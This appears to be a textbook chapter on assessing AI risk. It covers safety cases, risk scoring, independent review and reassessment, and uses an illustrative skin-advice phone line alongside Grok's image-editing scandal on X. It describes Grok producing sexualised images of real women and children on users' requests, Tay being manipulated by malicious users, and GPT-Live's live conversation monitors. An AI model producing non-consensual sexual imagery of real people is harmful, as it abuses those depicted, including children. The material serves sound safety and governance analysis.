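H1 and H2 in the health service's log are now rated 1D, so senior managers have to decide whether the skin-advice line can open. The log records what could go wrong and what the service did about it, but not why 1,000 observed calls are enough evidence or whether volunteers behave like worried callers. For that, the managers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

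### How a safety case joins the pieces

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals and the company must argue that it meets them. This suits industries that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

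In the health service's safety case, the ODD defines which calls the claim covers, the hazard log lists the dangers the argument must address, and the test results are the evidence. For H2, the mix-up between two moles, the case could look like this (figures are illustrative).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the operating conditions, the chance that a mix-up causes a death is below 0.1% a year |
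| Argument | Callers rarely confuse two moles, and when they do, the system asks about every mole on that part of the body, so a change in either one leads to an appointment |
| Evidence | Five mix-ups in 1,000 observed calls, tests with deliberate mix-ups, and clinic records |
| Assumption | Real callers confuse their moles about as often as the volunteers did |
| Limits | Calls in English or Spanish, on the model version that the service tested |

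The assumption that real callers would confuse their moles only as often as the volunteers did is weak. The volunteers knew that someone was watching, so they probably took more care than a frightened caller would. If real callers confused their moles four times as often, the estimate would rise from 0.03% to 0.12% a year and the service would have to stop. A manager who saw only "1D" in the log would have no reason to question the assumption.

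Habli and colleagues propose a pattern for connecting such arguments, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It has several levels:

- The ethics argument covers whether benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on the people affected. It has to rule out arrangements in which one group bears risk and gets no benefit.
- The system argument covers whether the system stays safe enough both inside and outside its operating conditions. It works through the hazards and the safety requirements that control them.
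- The model argument covers whether the model meets the requirements that the system places on it. For a general-purpose model, it also covers dangerous abilities and the controls on them.

The second level would require the health service to make a case about calls it doesn't intend to handle. For example, when a father phones about his baby's rash, the service would claim that a nurse takes over, and its evidence would be how quickly nurses actually answer.

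In one of the paper's examples, an AI system recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can harm these patients, and the system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. To reduce this hazard, the researchers changed the model's inputs and retrained it with a penalty for large dose changes. The rate fell to 8%, still more than double the clinicians' rate, so developers would have to explain in a safety case why 8% is acceptable.

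The health service can't retrain its model, so part of its safety case will depend on evidence from the maker. If the maker doesn't supply any, the service should leave that part visibly empty rather than fill it with a general statement about the maker's reputation.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of safety cases. Critics point out that there is little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation, and industries use them mainly because they seem sensible. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how they can become paperwork that does little for safety. The BIG argument is a structure illustrated with pieces of different projects, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on actual AI systems. Its main use to the health service is that someone who disagrees with the release can point to the exact step they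 think is wrong.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

The person who accepts residual risk should be able to delay the launch or pay for more mitigations, and should be accountable for what happens to callers. In the health service this could be the medical director, but it shouldn't be the assessor.

An assessor who also decides on release has a reason to find the risk acceptable. Murphy and Matthews (2026) describe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* how teams that build AI have strong incentives to call risks manageable, because a higher rating can delay the product or cost money. The top of H2's range is 0.08% a year, close to the 0.1% at which the service has to stop, and somebody under pressure to open the line on Monday could easily talk themselves into a slightly lower estimate.

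When the two jobs are separate, the executive who decides may not understand the evidence. Murphy and Matthews suggest giving executives facts they can check, such as the number of people affected, the test results and the known limitations. The medical director should also see the log's combined risk. H1 and H2 are each below the limit, but together they come to about 0.16% a year at the top of their ranges.

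OpenAI reports that, before it launched GPT-Live, its internal Safety Advisory Group determined that neither voice model, working without help from OpenAI's other models, could plausibly reach the High threshold in any category. A group like this can be independent of the product team, but it is still part of the company that wants to release the product.

Callers bear most of the risk on the skin-advice line, and they can't all give written consent. Habli and colleagues want affected people or their representatives to understand and accept the trade-offs. The service could show its safety case to a patients' group before the director signs the release decision, while there is still time to change the design. The decision should state the model version and operating conditions it covers, and the date it expires.

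### How assessments go wrong

In a paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Murphy and Matthews argue that organisations underestimate AI risks because they score likelihood and impact by intuition. Teams tend to expect good outcomes, stick to the first estimate they hear, and give too much weight to incidents they happen to remember. Under pressure to release, a team may accept slightly more risk each time until a dangerous practice seems normal.

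The paper mentions several well-known failures:

- Amazon's hiring system discriminated against women because of bias in its training data.
- Zillow's house-pricing algorithm kept overvaluing homes, which led to losses of $304 million and cuts to a quarter of the workforce.
- Knight Capital lost $440 million in an hour through a faulty trading algorithm.
- Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong after inadequate assessment of how malicious users might manipulate it.
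- Several AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 failed in clinics because of flaws in their training data.

These cases are weak evidence for the paper's explanation. Murphy and Matthews take them from other people's summaries and don't examine the companies' risk assessments, so the cases can't show that subjective scoring was to blame. A company could also score its risks carefully and then ignore the result.

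Their remedy is a list of 64 observable factors. To judge the risk of a biased decision, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected people are and whether there have been incidents before. This is better than guessing how likely a biased decision is, because someone else can check the answers.

The scoring is less convincing. A risk starts at 1 out of 5 for likelihood and for impact, and as a rule of thumb each relevant factor adds a point. The assessor then calculates:

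Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

A hazard with a likelihood of 4, an impact of 5 and a control rating of 3 scores 4 × 5 × 0.4 = 8. If the team rates its controls at 5, the score is zero, even for a hazard that could kill thousands of people. The score therefore depends heavily on the control rating, which a team in a hurry has an incentive to set too high. Murphy and Matthews want organisations to test the framework before anyone relies on it to reduce incidents.

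The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity or likelihood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It found, for instance, that Meta had not sufficiently examined advertisements that use AI to impersonate public figures. Meta had identified the risk of scams, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest these findings. If they are right, repeating the assessment every year achieved little because nobody acted on it.

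### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could tag the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask it to alter a photograph of a real person. Users had it undress women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

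The image tool became available only to subscribers, and Grok's account then announced limits for everyone on editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. Jones reported for the German broadcaster DW that X's statement of 14 January said xAI had blocked the generation of such images, but only where they were illegal, and did not name the countries.

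An assessor could have found this hazard with ordinary methods. In an afternoon, a tester could have tried giving the system a photograph of a stranger and asking it to undress them. Regulators are therefore asking, among other things, whether X looked for the hazard.

Under the DSA, a platform must do an extra risk assessment before adding functions that significantly change its risks, as MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X had done this assessment for Grok and sent the Commission a report. A senior Commission official told reporters that there were grounds to believe it had not, according to Jones. X may yet rebut this early suspicion.

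X produced annual risk assessments, and its August report included child sexual abuse material among the risks (X, 2025). Vergnolle examined three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok as a possible risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it judged that its controls were managing it. The reports' sections on protecting minors mostly concerned children's access to the platform, and so offered little protection to a child whose picture someone else uploads.

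In its 2026 risk report, X acknowledges that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But it treats the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere, as Scott and Jahangir found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

The UK regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). One issue was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires.

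Neither regulator had reached a decision on Grok by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that on 14 October it narrowed its case to illegal content, including whether X's risk assessment was good enough. Ofcom set aside the duties on children's risk assessment and safety without making findings on them. By then, X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, to which X can respond. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It planned another update before the end of the year.

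The January restrictions may not have worked fully. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even after users said the subjects had not consented.

### What outsiders can and can't see

Much of what the public knows about Grok's images comes from people who had no special access. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and found that around half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than Grok on X.

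Outsiders can measure a change like this without knowing its cause. A sample of finished images doesn't show how many requests the system refused, which filter stopped them, or whether users asked for fewer such images. It also doesn't show whether anyone at the company predicted the problem.

A regulator can find out more when it can both test a system and demand information about it. Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March 2026 with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. It also has legal powers to demand information, so it can compare what X wrote about its safeguards with what users encounter.

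Researchers and journalists depend on what companies and governments publish. The European Ombudsman recounts that when a journalist asked for X's first DSA risk report in 2023, the Commission refused in order to protect X's commercial interests. Platforms now publish such reports, but Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't establish whether a platform keeps its users safe.

Invited testers, such as GPT-Live's external red-teamers, can try a model without its usual filters, but they see only what the company chooses to show them.

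An outside reviewer of the skin-advice line should therefore be able to ring the real line as a caller would, read the log and the test recordings, and talk to nurses without a manager in the room.

### Whether outside review should be mandatory

The best argument for compulsory review is that the companies that most need it are the least likely to ask for it. A company that assesses itself can decide what to leave out, as X did when it left out Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. An outside reviewer with the right to widen the scope could have insisted on this before release.

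Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company in public, which is hard for an employee. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for refusing to introduce age verification across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the UK to go further than audits, with a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and strong sanctions.

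However, the Pornhub case also shows that an auditor can't make a company change. The DSA already requires outside audits of platforms like X, but those audits did not prevent the abuse of Grok. Annual audits are badly suited to a feature that can reach millions of people overnight. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

Badly designed review could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that such review could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. A company could point to its audit when a rejected applicant complained.

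A large platform could easily afford a review, but a small health service might not be able to. Good reviewers need to know both the field and AI, and there aren't many of them.

Requiring outside review before release makes sense when a mistake could kill someone, or when users could seriously harm people who never agreed to take part. The skin-advice line and Grok's image editing would qualify, but a tool that rewrites restaurant menus would not. The law should let reviewers choose their own tests and examine parts of the product that the company left out. It should also let a regulator delay a release when the company and the reviewer disagree, because otherwise compulsory review would mostly improve the documentation rather than the products.

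Rules can also cover only some of the ways people access a system. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* points out that the DSA didn't cover Grok's separate website and apps, so harmful abilities remained available there while enforcement pressure on X increased. Before approving one way of accessing an ability, a reviewer should look for others.

### When to reopen an assessment

Approval covers the system as the service tested it. The service should reopen the assessment for any of the changes below and complete it before the change goes live.

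| Change | Example on the skin-advice line | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The maker replaces the model | Every test whose result depends on the model |
| Modality | Callers can send video | The operating conditions, the hazard search and tests of the new combinations |
| Tool | The system can book and cancel appointments | The analysis of unsafe control actions, and tests of permissions |
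| User group | Teenagers can ring without a parent | Tests with teenagers, and the rules on consent and handover |
| Use | Doctors use the advice to decide which patients to see first | The whole assessment, from the choice of application |
| Incident | A caller who heard "no appointment" turns out to have a melanoma | The part of the argument that failed, and every hazard that relied on it |

A developer can name in advance a change that will trigger a reassessment, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live. It described the voice models' own cybersecurity risk as "highly constrained" at launch because they lacked broad access to tools and couldn't execute code. It promised to reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. This is sound, because the argument for low risk depends on those limits and would no longer hold if they were lifted.

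But the promise covers only part of the system. If OpenAI upgraded a model that GPT-Live passes harder work to, the voice service could do more even if GPT-Live and its tools stayed the same. An assessor should therefore treat a change to any model the system can call as a change to the system.

Companies can also put an existing model to a new use. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission is examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. Tests of how Grok edits photographs would reveal little about which posts it promotes, so this use needs its own assessment.

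Incidents are the hardest trigger to notice on the skin-advice line, because callers who wrongly stay at home don't report back. The service could ring a random sample of callers who stayed at home after three months, and ask local clinics each month whether any new melanoma patient had used the line. Near misses also count as incidents. If a nurse happens to catch a mix-up that the system missed, the argument for H2 may be wrong even though nobody was hurt.

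Some changes are too gradual for anyone to announce, such as callers switching to phones with different cameras, or small exceptions to the operating conditions adding up. The service should therefore set a date for a new assessment even if nothing obvious has changed, and start it by checking which assumptions in the safety case are no longer true.

### Keeping up with new versions

If, for example, the maker releases a new model every six weeks and a full assessment takes ten weeks, the service will still be testing one version when the next arrives. It could stay on an old version for a while, but the maker will eventually withdraw that version, and it may have security faults that newer ones fix.

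Each update also adds risk. If each had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, eight updates a year would carry about a 15% chance of at least one such fault (1 − 0.98⁸). Taking two updates a year would reduce this to about 4%, if each were no riskier than before. The health service therefore has good reason to skip versions that contain no fixes it needs.

It also doesn't have to start again each time. How much it can reuse depends on what each piece of evidence is about.

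| Evidence | Does it survive a new model version? |
|---|---|
| How severe a missed melanoma is | Yes |
| How often callers confuse two moles | Mostly, unless the new version asks its questions differently |
| Tests of the timer and tool permissions | Yes, if the surrounding software is the same |
| Safety requirements and pass marks | Yes, as a starting point |
| Photographs and recordings for tests | Yes, but some may need replacing |
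| How often the model gives wrong advice | No |

The 2,000 clean calls that supported H1's new rating are only partly valid as evidence for a new model. The software that withholds "no appointment" hasn't changed, but a new model might misunderstand a caller who says "I can sort of see it in the mirror", so the service has to test the model's part again. It can't add 300 clean calls on the new version to the 2,000 on the old one and claim 2,300, because the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't.

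Replaying old inputs can still save time. Suppose nurses have graded the system's advice on 2,000 pairs of photographs and written histories, and the new version gives the same advice on 1,940 of them. The nurses only have to grade the other 60, and can spend the time saved on new cases. Recorded calls are less useful for testing a whole conversation, because a recorded caller can't answer a question that wasn't asked in the original call, so the service needs new volunteers for that test.

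OpenAI skipped the tests for AI self-improvement on GPT-Live because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. This is reasonable when the question is whether a model is too powerful, provided that someone has tested the stronger model and the weaker one has no abilities that the stronger one lacks. It doesn't work for ordinary mistakes, which a weaker model may make more often. If a maker's best model passes a test on skin advice, for example, a builder can't assume that a smaller, cheaper model is also safe to give it.

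OpenAI also carried over its monitoring and enforcement systems from text, but speech needed additions. A filter can check a whole written answer before the user sees it, but a voice system may already have spoken part of its answer before the check is finished. GPT-Live's safeguards therefore check the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt the answer, play a spoken warning or end the call. Ending the call on a health line could cut off someone who needs help, so the health service would have to transfer the caller to a nurse instead, and test that transfer again after every update.
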